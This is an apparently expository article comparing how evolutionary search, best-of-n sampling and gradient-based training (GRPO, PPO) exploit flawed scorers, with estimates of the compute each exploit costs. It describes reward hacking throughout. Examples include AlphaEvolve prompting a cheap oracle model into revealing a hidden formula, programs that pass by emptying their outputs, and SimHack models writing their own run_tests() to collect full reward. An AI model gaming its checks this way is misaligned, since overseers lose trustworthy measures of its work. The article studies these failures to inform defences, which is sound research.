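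Oved and colleagues applied the same checks to the samples on the other tasks but don't report how many failed, so we can't tell whether sampling also produced the empty broadcasts, the false prices or the servers that ignored 98% of requests. The run with 69 exploits makes it clear that evolution can copy a successful one, but we don't know how likely it is to discover one.

The choice of model may also matter. On the systems tasks, the audit found 3 scheduling exploits among 120 winning programs with gpt-5-mini and none among 118 with gemini-2.5-flash, but that difference could easily be chance. Three of the winning Cloudcast programs from gemini-2.5-flash still reported the wrong price.

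### How much of evolution's advantage remained

Researchers usually give evolution and independent sampling the same number of proposals, so evolution gets about six times as much computation. An evolutionary prompt contains the program to edit and part of the archive, both of which grow during the run, whereas a sampling prompt contains only the task. On average, a proposal used about 23,000 tokens with OpenEvolve, 27,000 with EvoX and 34,000 with AdaEvolve. An independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000.

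Oved and colleagues removed the exploits and repeated the comparison with equal numbers of tokens. The table gives the best evolutionary score divided by the best sampling score, as a range over the three search methods.

| Task | Cost of a proposal, relative to a sample | Score ratio at equal proposals | Score ratio at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 6.0 | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Cloudcast | 5.8 | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
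| Circle packing | 4.6 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| PRISM | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When both used the same number of tokens, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of task and method, and sampling was slightly ahead in one. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution won by 23% to 28%.

Oved and colleagues emphasise the token accounting, but the audit changed the most impressive result more. Matching tokens lowered the average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07. It left AdaEvolve's ratio on transaction scheduling at 5.06, because the search found the exploit early, using few tokens. Removing the exploit lowered that ratio to 1.02.

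The small margins may understate what evolution can do. The samples ran out after 28 to 48 million tokens, depending on the task, so the comparison covers only about a fifth of the evolutionary runs' proposals. By then sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks, while evolution was still improving. With gemini-2.5-flash, evolution's average ratio at equal tokens was 1.30 on the systems tasks, and 1.53 to 1.59 on Cloudcast. The value of evolution therefore depends on the task and the model, so the 5% figure may not hold for others.

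### AlphaEvolve and its leaking verifiers

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in a problem's setup instead of solving the problem. They blame verifiers that checked a condition at only some of the infinitely many points where it had to hold, and cheap language models that didn't follow instructions.

Their first problem had a numerical flaw. They asked AlphaEvolve for a mathematical function, and the scorer estimated areas under curves derived from it. AlphaEvolve always eventually proposed a highly irregular function that received an impossibly high score. For example, suppose a program estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 from its height at 1,000 evenly spaced points. If a function equals 1 at those points and 0 everywhere else, the area under it is 0, but the program estimates 1.

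The researchers didn't repair that scorer, but they say they would now allow only step functions, which stay constant over intervals of a fixed width. The area under a step function is the sum of each step's height times its width, so the scorer can calculate it without estimating what happens between sample points.

The researchers did repair a flaw in a guessing game. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that identified hidden mathematical functions, with a reward of 1,000 units for each correct answer. The program could spend 1 unit to learn a function's value at a point, or 10 units to ask a simple question of a language model that had access to the function but was instructed never to reveal it completely. Scoring one program took hundreds of calls to this model, so the researchers had to use a very cheap one.

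At first, AlphaEvolve's programs asked the cheap model sensible questions about the function, such as whether it was periodic. Later programs worded their questions in ways that sometimes led the model to repeat the formula in its answer. For example, the model might begin by saying that it was easy to decide whether 1/(x+6) was periodic. The search then favoured programs that extracted the formula as quickly as possible.

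The researchers restricted the model to "yes" or "no" and treated any other reply as "yes". This closed the loophole, because a one-word answer can't contain a formula. The model's wrong answers still limited how well the programs could play, but the programs outperformed others that had no access to a language model.

In another problem, the researchers anticipated an exploit. They asked AlphaEvolve for seven infinitely long cylinders of equal width that all touch one another. The standard formula for the distance between two lines divides by a number that approaches zero as the lines become parallel, so rounding errors can become very large. To stop AlphaEvolve from exploiting this with nearly parallel cylinders, the researchers wrote the scorer to require all the contacts to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100.

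### Checking the answer exactly

A search can safely use an imperfect scorer if a separate check can prove that its final answer is correct. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) had such a check in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. The exponent, ω, is defined so that the best possible method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes roughly n^ω steps. The paper lowered the known upper limit on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177.

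The researchers first wrote a gradient-based optimiser for a problem with nearly seven million adjustable numbers, and AlphaEvolve then edited it. Each version ran for about five hours on a graphics processor, and its score was the limit on ω it reached. The improvement was only 0.000162, so a small numerical error could have produced a false record.

An existing theorem protects against this. It says that ω is at most Ω for any solution that satisfies the problem's constraints, however someone found it. The main constraint in this case is

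E + MΩ ≥ 8 log₂ 7

where E and M are quantities calculated from the solution. The optimiser used floating-point numbers, which computers round after each operation. For the final check, Dupont and colleagues converted the solution to exact fractions and recalculated everything from them.

Logarithms such as log₂ 7 usually can't be written as fractions, so the researchers replaced each one with a fraction slightly above or below it, whichever made the constraint harder to satisfy. For example, replacing log₂ 7 (about 2.8073549) with 2.80736 makes the right-hand side slightly too large. If the inequality still holds, it also holds for the true value. A solution that relied on a rounding error would fail the check or prove only a weaker limit.

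Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors, but it can't add a requirement the scorer lacks. The transaction scorer could have calculated throughput exactly and still accepted a schedule with 3 transactions. The check on ω works because the theorem states everything a valid solution must satisfy. No comparable theorem guarantees that a solar structure will stand up or that a simulated panel will collect the same energy on a roof.

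An exact check at the end of a search also can't recover the computation already used on exploits. On one AlphaEvolve problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast floating-point verifier, which could let false solutions through, with a slower one that used exact fractions. The fast verifier lets a search try more candidates, but the exact one will reject them all if they all come to depend on the fast one's errors. Similarly, Oved and colleagues had to drop three scheduling runs because every program near the top of the archive was the exploit.

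## Do search methods game the score more than gradient-based training does?

Researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms have long known that these algorithms readily find loopholes. Lehman writes that nearly all such researchers have seen unwanted behaviour maximise a score that looked sensible. Qiu and colleagues, however, claim that evolution strategies, one branch of the family, are inherently less susceptible to reward hacking than reinforcement learning and other gradient-based methods.

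Both claims could be true. Lehman says that gaming is common in evolution but doesn't say it is more common there than elsewhere, and the anecdotes give no rates. Many of the anecdotes involve algorithms that keep their best candidates, whereas Qiu and colleagues' strategy discards every candidate and keeps only the centre of the distribution it samples them from. Few researchers have run the methods against the same scorer, which a fair comparison requires.

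### A language model rewarded for short answers

Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about seven billion parameters, to answer questions briefly. The reward was

R = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

with length in characters. They reported it on a scale where 1 means exactly the right length and 0 means 2,000 characters off. The training set had two questions: the sum of 3 and 5, and whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. The target answers were "8" and "No".

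This scorer is inadequate because it checks an answer's length but not whether the answer is right. For the question "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" scores 1, but so does any other five-character string. The correct sentence "Paris is the capital of France." scores 0.987 because it is 26 characters too long, while a single meaningless symbol scores 0.998 because it is only four characters too short.

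The researchers trained the model with an OpenAI-style evolution strategy and with GRPO, the policy-gradient method that compares each response with the average of its group. Both methods generated 30 responses per question in each of 1,000 iterations. The researchers ran each setting four times with different random seeds.

GRPO often includes a penalty for drifting from the original model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

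KL = E[ln π(y) − ln π₀(y)]

where π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives to a response y, π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives to it, and E is the average over the trained model's responses. KL is zero if the two models behave identically. If the trained model gives each of its responses ten times the probability that the original did, KL is ln 10, or about 2.3. The penalised training in effect maximises R − β·KL, so a larger β holds the model closer to where it started.

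GRPO sometimes produced short answers made of nonsensical symbols when the penalty coefficient β was zero or 0.01. Larger penalties prevented this. The evolution strategy never produced such answers, even without a penalty. The table gives results on eight new questions for the settings whose average reward exceeded 0.85.

| Method | Penalty β | Noise σ | Reward | KL divergence | Did any models hack? |
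|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | – | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | yes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | – | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | yes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | – | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | no |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | – | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | no |
| Evolution strategy | none | 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | no |
| Evolution strategy | none | 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | no |

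The evolution strategy achieved the highest reward, stayed closer to the original model, and varied much less from run to run. But Qiu and colleagues left the hacked models out of the averages, which makes the first two rows hard to interpret. A model that answered all eight test questions with a single symbol would miss the target length by about 1.9 characters on average and score 0.999. The evolution strategy's best average was 0.919, which means its answers missed by about 160 characters. The hacked GRPO models may therefore have scored well above anything the evolution strategy reached.

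Qiu and colleagues point out that the evolution strategy avoided hacking even though its reward was comparable to GRPO's at the two lowest penalties. But the GRPO models with comparable reward didn't hack either. The evolution strategy may be less prone to hacking, or it may not have raised the score enough to reach the exploit.

The number of runs is also small. Each average in the first two rows has a standard deviation across runs, so at least two of the four models at each setting must have been clean. Between two and four of the eight GRPO models therefore hacked. The evolution strategy had no hacks in 12 runs, four at each of three noise settings. If hacking were equally likely in all 20 runs, two hacks would both fall in GRPO runs about 15% of the time, and four hacks would all fall there about 1.4% of the time. The evidence is suggestive if two models hacked and fairly strong if four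 did, but the table doesn't give the count.

### Why the evolution strategy might have avoided the symbols

One of the two main explanations Qiu and colleagues offer is that GRPO adds randomness at every token (a word or piece of a word), so it has many chances to sample a single odd symbol. The evolution strategy adds noise to the parameters once and generates the whole response without further randomness.

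Suppose the original model gave a one-symbol answer once in 10,000 responses. A GRPO run that sampled 30 responses to a question in each of 1,000 iterations would have a 95% chance of drawing at least one. That response would score far better than the rest of its group, and training would make it more likely. In the evolution strategy, each altered model always chose its most likely next token, so the one-symbol answer could not be rewarded until a parameter change made that symbol the most likely token.

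This account seems plausible, but it attributes the difference as much to how tokens are chosen as to the algorithm. An evolution strategy can also score models on randomly sampled responses, and running it that way would show how much of the difference comes from token choice.

The other explanation is that an evolution strategy maximises the average score over many randomly altered copies of a model, so an exploit does badly if most nearby models score poorly, as in the example of the narrow flaw on a line. This requires the exploit to be narrow, and this one may not be. Printing one symbol in reply to everything is very simple behaviour, and it might well survive a small random change to the model. One could check by adding the strategy's noise to a GRPO model that learned the exploit and counting how many of the altered copies still print symbols. If most of them do, averaging can't have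 protected the evolution strategy.

Qiu and colleagues support their broader claim by citing the earlier comparison by Lehman, Chen and colleagues, which found that evolution strategies produced policies that held up better under random changes to their parameters. Such policies may still fail to do the intended task, because an exploit that works over a wide range of parameters would also hold up under these changes.

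Qiu and colleagues also suggest that noise in the parameters smooths out a jagged reward, which would make training more stable, though they say direct evidence for this is still missing. They gave GRPO a reasonable chance, testing 11 values of the penalty and doing extra runs at lower learning rates. Still, they tested only one reward and one model, and they were proposing the method that won.

### Small divergence, large drift

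Qiu and colleagues treat a low KL divergence as a sign that the model has kept its earlier abilities, and suggest that models trained with evolution strategies are less likely to lose their ethical guardrails. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They used Qiu and colleagues' implementation to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. During training, they tested the model on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage.

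With the evolution strategy, the model came close to its best Countdown score after about 200 iterations, but its accuracy on HellaSwag kept falling after that, to about 10% below its best. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed roughly level. After 500 iterations, the evolution strategy had moved the model's weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. GRPO left about 95% of the weights within a millionth of their original values, while the evolution strategy changed most weights by more than that.

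The update rule probably explains much of this. Because it uses z-scores, trivial differences between candidates produce steps as long as important differences do. With 30 candidates and the learning rate of 0.0005 that Qiu and colleagues used for Countdown, a step moves a typical parameter by about 0.0005/√30, or 0.00009. If the steps went in random directions, 500 of them would move it by about 0.002, which is 2,000 times the threshold of a millionth. The steps also don't get shorter once the model has learned the task, as long as some candidates score better than others, which fits the continued decline on HellaSwag.

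The two studies are compatible. Qiu and colleagues measured divergence on eight simple questions much like the ones in training, and a model can behave almost as before on those while getting worse at something else. Forgetting isn't specification gaming, since the gains on Countdown were real, but a designer who switches to an evolution strategy to avoid nonsense symbols could lose other abilities that the score doesn't measure. It is hard to say how much, because Abdi and colleagues tracked forgetting with one model and one older task.

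Abdi and colleagues also found that GRPO did better on seven of eight model-task combinations, including Countdown, where Qiu and colleagues had found that the evolution strategy did better. They suggest that differences in implementation, settings or evaluation may explain the disagreement. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) removed one such difference by turning off GRPO's KL penalty, so that neither method had explicit regularisation. None of this tests the conciseness result. A program can verify Countdown answers, so a model has much less room to score well with nonsense.

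### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning on the same reward model

An older comparison, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), measured how true performance changes as optimisation continues, instead of counting hacked runs. It studied reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Asking people to judge every response would have cost too much, so the paper used the "gold" score from a reward model with six billion parameters as the measure of true performance.

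The researchers used the gold model to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised a language model's responses for a proxy's score, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, a policy-gradient method. PPO had no KL penalty except in one set of runs.

To use KL as a common measure, the researchers needed its value for best-of-n, and there is a formula for it:

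KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The derivation uses each response's rank u, the share of the original model's responses that score lower. For a single response, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n responses has a rank below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its probability density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. KL is the average of the logarithm of this density, ln n + (n − 1)·E[ln u]. For the best of n, E[ln u] is −1/n, so KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

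The result is about 1.4 for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. These values assume that no two responses tie. With ties, the true divergence can be smaller. For example, a model that always gives the same answer doesn't change at all, however many samples we draw.

For both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score continued to climb. If d is the square root of KL, the curves that fitted best were

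Best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data with n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

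The answer depends on whether we compare the methods at equal KL or at equal proxy score. Best-of-n improves the response and starts to game the proxy at a lower KL than reinforcement learning does, so search is more prone to gaming by that measure. At a given proxy score, the two methods look much alike, though reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores and eventually reaches a higher gold score.

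Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor way to compare how much optimisation two methods have applied. A model can change its style in ways that affect neither score, which raises KL without optimising anything. The low KL figures for the evolution strategy therefore indicate that its answers changed less, but not that it would have avoided the symbols if it had pushed the reward as high as 0.999.

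Best-of-n also can't make any response more than n times as likely as it was, because the density n·uⁿ⁻¹ is never greater than n. If the original model produces an exploit once in a million responses, best-of-1,000 will return it at most about once in a thousand. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the model that the previous update produced, so the increases can multiply until the exploit appears nearly every time.

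### Why the gold score fell

Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Then when the proxy score rises, the gold score still rises, on average by half as much.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may still give longer answers higher scores after the extra words have stopped helping. This flaw is broad and worsens gradually, so a method can exploit it without finding one lucky candidate, which may be why the two methods' scores followed such similar paths. Larger proxies and more training data both reduced the problem, while a larger language model didn't make it noticeably worse.

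Later studies extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning curve to methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true performance, the curve had half the error of a simple quadratic fit. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studied both best-of-n and PPO, and scored responses with several reward models instead of one to reduce overoptimization.

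Gao and colleagues had found no tidy rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their mathematical model, the gain in true performance is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is how much true quality varies between responses, K is the limit on KL, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all responses relevant to a given question.

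The second term in the brackets arises because the data cover few responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of them relevant to the question. Any choice among the remaining responses is a guess. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is at most about σ√(2 ln m) above the mean, so the gain supported by the data is limited to what the best of those 2pM responses would give. Once K is large enough to reach that limit, further optimisation raises only the proxy score. For best-of-n, K is close to ln n − 1, so the largest useful n grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data.

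Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule fitted well for both best-of-n and policy tilting, which reweights the original model's responses according to their proxy scores. This suggests that the difference between Gao and colleagues' two curves has more to do with the path PPO takes than with any general contrast between search and training. That is only a hint, though, because tilting isn't the same as training a network by gradients.

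### Images that fooled the same classifiers

Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune ran evolution and gradient ascent against image classifiers in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). The score was the classifier's confidence that an image belonged to a particular class, such as an animal. Evolution needed only this score, while gradient ascent also backpropagated through the classifier to calculate how each pixel should change.

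Evolution and gradient ascent both produced images that no person would recognise but that the classifiers labelled with near-certainty. Gradient ascent produced one kind of image, and evolution produced two others, depending on how the researchers encoded the images. When every pixel was a separate number, the evolved images looked like television static. The other encoding used a small network to generate the whole picture, so one mutation could alter a pattern everywhere, and the results were regular designs.

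The encoding thus changed how the exploit looked, even when the optimiser was still an evolutionary algorithm. All three procedures could reach the flaw, presumably because the classifiers gave confident answers across large regions of possible images unlike anything in their training data.

### What decides which method games the score

These comparisons give no good reason to rank search as a whole above or below gradient-based training. The details of a method predict how much it games the score better than whether it uses search or gradients. GRPO did worse than an evolution strategy in one experiment, best-of-n looked better or worse than PPO depending on the measure, and every method fooled the image classifiers.

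Whether a search method resists exploits depends partly on its selection rule. If one of the 30 altered models in the conciseness experiment had answered everything with a symbol, the evolution strategy would have blended its noise with that of the 29 others. A genetic algorithm with elitism would have copied that model unchanged into the next generation. Qiu and colleagues' result is therefore no reason to expect genetic algorithms, or program searches that keep an archive, to resist exploits. An exploit can also be selected without beating the best possible answer. "Paris" outscores a single symbol, but the symbol can still win if the other models answer in full sentences.

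Which method games the score more can also depend on whether the noise is in the tokens or the parameters. Random tokens will turn up an exploit as small as a single odd symbol, while noise in the parameters is better at finding habits that run through a whole response. The conciseness experiment could therefore have come out the other way with a different flaw in the reward.

A wide flaw removes much of the difference between methods, as it did for the image classifiers. When the flaw is narrow, randomness can make it hard to exploit reliably. An evolution strategy with fixed noise keeps this advantage, but policy-gradient training can lose it as it proceeds. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a known problem with GRPO called entropy collapse, in which the model concentrates its probability on fewer and fewer responses. Once that happens, even an exploit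 that needs every token to be right can work reliably.

Penalties can matter more than any of these. When training maximises R − β·KL, the best possible policy has a simple form:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β)

If two responses earn the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for both, so their probabilities keep the ratio they had in the original model. "Paris" and a string of five random symbols earn the same reward, but the original model would produce "Paris" far more often. A penalty preserves that difference, and nothing preserves it when β = 0. This is probably why a modest penalty was enough to stop the model from producing the symbols.

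It also means a penalty is only as good as the original model. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), the scorer accepted some exploits as well as correct answers. In one setting, training without a penalty reduced the exploits' share of accepted answers. Raising β to 0.3 cancelled this improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Gao and colleagues found no benefit from a penalty either. In their experiments it acted much like stopping training early, although they warned that this could depend on the settings.

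Both families can use all of these protections. For example, a designer could subtract a KL penalty from the score in an evolution strategy, since calculating the penalty requires the models' probabilities but no gradients. The families differ in where they store an exploit. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) used the same reward function for GRPO and for an evolutionary search in which a language model combined and rewrote strategies. The search leaves the model unchanged and stores any exploit in the text of a strategy, which someone can read and delete. GRPO stores it in the model's weights, where it could affect answers to other questions.

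## How much computation does an exploit cost?

Two methods that can reach the same exploit may need very different amounts of computation. The difference matters because an exploit that takes a thousand tries to find will turn up in many projects, while one that takes a billion may never turn up. However, researchers measure computation in several units, and a method that seems to need little computation in one unit can seem to need a lot in another.

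### What to count

The simplest unit for a search is the evaluation, and the basic formula is

cost = N × G × c

where N is the number of candidates per generation, G is the number of generations and c is the cost of one evaluation. Feldt's later braking runs, for example, had 1,000 × 200 = 200,000 evaluations, or five million simulated landings. An aircraft that brakes evenly from 100 metres per second over 335 metres stops in 6.7 seconds, which takes 107 steps in Feldt's simulator. Five million landings of that length would take about 535 million simulator steps. The three totals sound very different, but they describe the same run.

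Processor-hours are the number of processors multiplied by the hours each one runs. Elapsed time is how long the researcher waits. The candidates in one generation don't depend on each other, so they can run at the same time, but each generation can start only after the previous one finishes. In the Q*bert study, each processor evaluated two candidates per generation, so Chrabaszcz and colleagues note that ten hours on 400 processors is roughly the same as five hours on 800. Both come to 4,000 processor-hours. Best-of-n sampling has only one generation, so with enough processors it takes no longer than its slowest evaluation.

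The number of processor-hours a search takes depends on the processor. A count of floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a program performs, avoids this problem but leaves out the time a processor spends waiting for data. For program search, tokens are often the best unit, because the language model can use far more computation than running the programs it writes.

The formula gives the computation for one run, which may not find an exploit. If a fraction q of runs find one, the average computation per exploit is the computation per run divided by q. The formula leaves out the runs researchers use to choose settings.

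### A ranking that depends on the unit

Pourchot and Sigaud compared an evolution strategy, the cross-entropy method (CEM), with a gradient-based method, TD3, on five simulated robots. CEM samples a generation of policies, then refits the mean and spread of its sampling distribution to the best half. TD3 trains a second network to predict future reward and improves the policy by backpropagating through that network. Each method had one million simulator steps, and the scores are averages over ten runs.

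| Robot | CEM | TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,940 | 9,630 |
| Hopper | 1,055 | 3,355 |
| Walker2D | 928 | 3,808 |
| Ant | 487 | 4,027 |
| Swimmer | 351 | 63 |

TD3 won on four of the five robots because it learns from individual steps and stores them, so it can reuse each one many times. CEM learns only from each episode's total score, so if every episode lasts 1,000 steps, a million steps give it 1,000 numbers to learn from. Evolution strategies can also reuse old evaluations. In earlier work this had cut the number they needed by a factor of ten, but it made little difference on these robots. Pourchot and Sigaud think the gradient probably gave TD3 a misleading direction on Swimmer.

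TD3 used much more arithmetic per simulator step, though. After each step it updated its networks on a batch of 100 stored steps. Backpropagation takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, in which a network computes its output, so each update takes at least as much arithmetic as 300 forward passes. CEM needed one forward pass per step. If the simulator is slow, as a detailed model of airflow would be, TD3 needs less total computation on four of these robots. If the simulator needs almost no computation, CEM could run for hundreds of times as many steps with the same amount of arithmetic. It might then catch up, but the experiment didn't test that.

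### What leaving out backpropagation saves

A network's forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Backpropagation takes about four more. A method that needs only the forward pass therefore saves about two thirds of the network's arithmetic. Salimans and colleagues reported this saving per episode for their evolution strategy in 2017. Such a method also saves memory, since backpropagation has to store intermediate results.

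Leaving out backpropagation saves a larger share of the total compute when the network accounts for more of c. If an episode takes 20 seconds in the simulator, 1 second for forward passes and 2 seconds for backpropagation, leaving out backpropagation cuts the total from 23 seconds to 21, or by about 9%.

For language models, an evolution strategy can use less than a third as much computation per answer as a method such as GRPO. Both generate the answer, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, but GRPO then processes the answer again to train on it, which takes about six more. For a 500-token answer from a model with seven billion parameters, the evolution strategy uses about 7 trillion operations and GRPO about 28 trillion. The difference in time is usually smaller, because a model generates tokens one after another but can train on all the tokens of an answer at once.

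### More data in less time

Two training methods can compare very differently depending on whether we measure data, computation or time. On Atari games, Salimans and colleagues' evolution strategy used 3 to 10 times as much data as A3C, a policy-gradient method. It needed about a third as much computation for the same amount of data, so the total computation was roughly similar. With 720 processor cores, training took an hour, compared with a day for the published A3C results. The evolution strategy scored higher than A3C on 23 games and lower on 28.

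In one comparison on simulated robots, an evolution strategy needed up to about eight times as many simulator steps as TRPO, a policy-gradient method, on the harder tasks, but as few as a third as many on some easier ones.

The evolution strategy was fast because its processors barely had to communicate. Each processor can regenerate the others' noise from a short random seed, so they only exchange seeds and scores, whereas processors that share gradients may have to send millions of numbers. Training a simulated humanoid to walk took about 11 hours on one machine with 18 cores and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. The larger run finished about 66 times faster but used only about 20% more computation, 240 core-hours instead of about 200. Someone with a large cluster may therefore be able to find an exploit in minutes even if the search needs many evaluations.

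### The dimension penalty

Each evaluation gives a search only one number, rather than a gradient with one number for every parameter, so in the worst case the search needs more evaluations as the number of parameters grows.

Let g be the true gradient of the score with respect to d parameters. A simple search draws a random vector ε, measures how quickly the score changes in that direction (g·ε), and estimates the gradient as (g·ε)ε. This estimate is correct on average, but its average squared length is (d + 2)‖g‖², so when d is large the estimate is almost all noise.

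The noise forces the search to take small steps. If a method takes a step of size η along an estimate ĝ, the score rises by at least

η(g·ĝ) − ½Lη²‖ĝ‖²

where L is the sharpest curvature of the score in any direction. With the true gradient, the best step size is 1/L, and the guaranteed gain is ‖g‖²/2L. With the noisy estimate, the best step size is 1/(L(d + 2)), and the average guaranteed gain is ‖g‖²/(2L(d + 2)). Each step gains 1/(d + 2) as much, so the search needs about d times as many steps.

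In *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017) proved that search methods that use only scores usually need at most about d times as many steps as standard gradient methods, where d is the number of parameters being searched. In *Optimal Rates for Zero-Order Convex Optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2015) proved that no method using only scores can avoid this increase in the worst case, apart from constant and sometimes logarithmic factors. In their setting, the error after T evaluations shrinks like √(d/T) instead of √(1/T), so reaching the same error takes d times as many evaluations.

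Both results apply to convex problems, where the objective is shaped like a single bowl. We can infer little from them about an isolated flaw surrounded by regions where the objective is flat, since the gradient there is zero and backpropagation has no advantage.

### Why 30 candidates can be enough

Qiu and colleagues trained language models with billions of parameters using only 30 candidates per generation, or 15,000 candidates over 500 generations. If the worst case had applied, with one evaluation per parameter for each gradient step, a model with seven billion parameters could have needed 700 billion evaluations for a task that took only 100 gradient steps.

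The worst case assumes that the score curves sharply in every direction. If it curves in only k directions and is straight or flat in the others, the same derivation gives a penalty of at most k + 2, however many parameters the model has. Averaging the estimates from 30 candidates reduces the penalty to about 1 + (k + 1)/30. With k = 100, the search would need about 4.4 times as many steps as a method with the exact gradient.

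Qiu and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning may effectively involve far fewer dimensions than the model has parameters, but they find it counterintuitive that such small populations succeed and do not settle on a cause. Earlier studies used 10,000 candidates or more for models with only millions of parameters.

If this explanation is right, even a very large network has little protection against exploits. Answering every question with the same symbol may require changes in only a few directions, while learning the intended skill may require changes in many. A search could then find the exploit with less computation than it would need to find the skill.

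The figure of 30 also understates the work, because each candidate was scored on its answers to many puzzles. The training set in the Countdown experiments had 200 puzzles. If every candidate answered all of them, there were 6,000 answers to score in each generation and three million in the whole run.

Qiu and colleagues compared the evolution strategy with PPO and GRPO on Countdown, using seven models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each method the same number of scored answers, and the evolution strategy reached the highest accuracy. Comparing the methods at equal amounts of arithmetic would favour the evolution strategy even more, since it did no backpropagation.

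The evolution strategy would also look better if the comparison counted tuning runs, because it used the same settings for all seven models, while the researchers chose the best of four combinations of KL penalty and learning rate for each pairing of a model with PPO or GRPO. But Abdi and colleagues found that GRPO did better on Countdown in their own runs. The comparison is good evidence that a search over billions of parameters can be sample-efficient, but not that it usually needs fewer samples than policy-gradient training.

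### What the search exploits cost

The canonical evolution strategy found the million-point bug in one of its three Q*bert runs. Each run took 4,000 processor-hours, so the simplest estimate is 12,000 processor-hours per exploit. This estimate is very uncertain because the confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 1% to 91%, so the average could be anywhere from 4,400 to more than 400,000 processor-hours.

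Even the estimate of 12,000 processor-hours depends on choosing Q*bert after seeing the results. Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran the same strategy three times on each of eight games, using 96,000 processor-hours in total, and reported this kind of bug in only one game. The larger figure is probably a better starting point for estimating how much computation it takes to find a major bug in an unfamiliar Atari game.

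The floating solar panels took much less computation to find. The best design in that search was candidate 104, so if candidates were numbered in the order they were proposed, the first exploit took at most 104 proposals. Oved and colleagues measured 23,000 to 34,000 tokens per proposal in other program searches. At that rate, 104 proposals would use about 2.4 to 3.5 million tokens. In their own experiments, the search used about 270 million tokens for each run that the nearly empty transaction schedule won.

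### When hacking takes over a training run

The best figures on how much computation gradient-based training takes come from a large set of runs on programming problems. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) used GRPO to train two versions of the language model Qwen3, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, they told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would check its code, but they didn't show it the function. A model could write its own run_tests() with easy tests or none, and the scorer would run it.

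Code earned 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 for passing either the real tests or the model's own tests. A model could therefore earn all 3.5 points without solving the problem.

The 110 runs with the larger model took about 5,400 hours on A100 graphics processors (GPUs), an average of 49 GPU-hours per run. Each run used four GPUs, so runs lasted about 12 hours on average. The average run had 193 training steps, each taking about a quarter of a GPU-hour.

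Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the model's answers exploit the flaw. The first exploit comes earlier, possibly much earlier. Suppose the original model exploits the flaw once in 1,000 answers. At the default 256 answers per step, it has a 95% chance of doing so within 12 steps, which take about 3 GPU-hours. If onset then came at step 100, reaching it would take about 25 GPU-hours.

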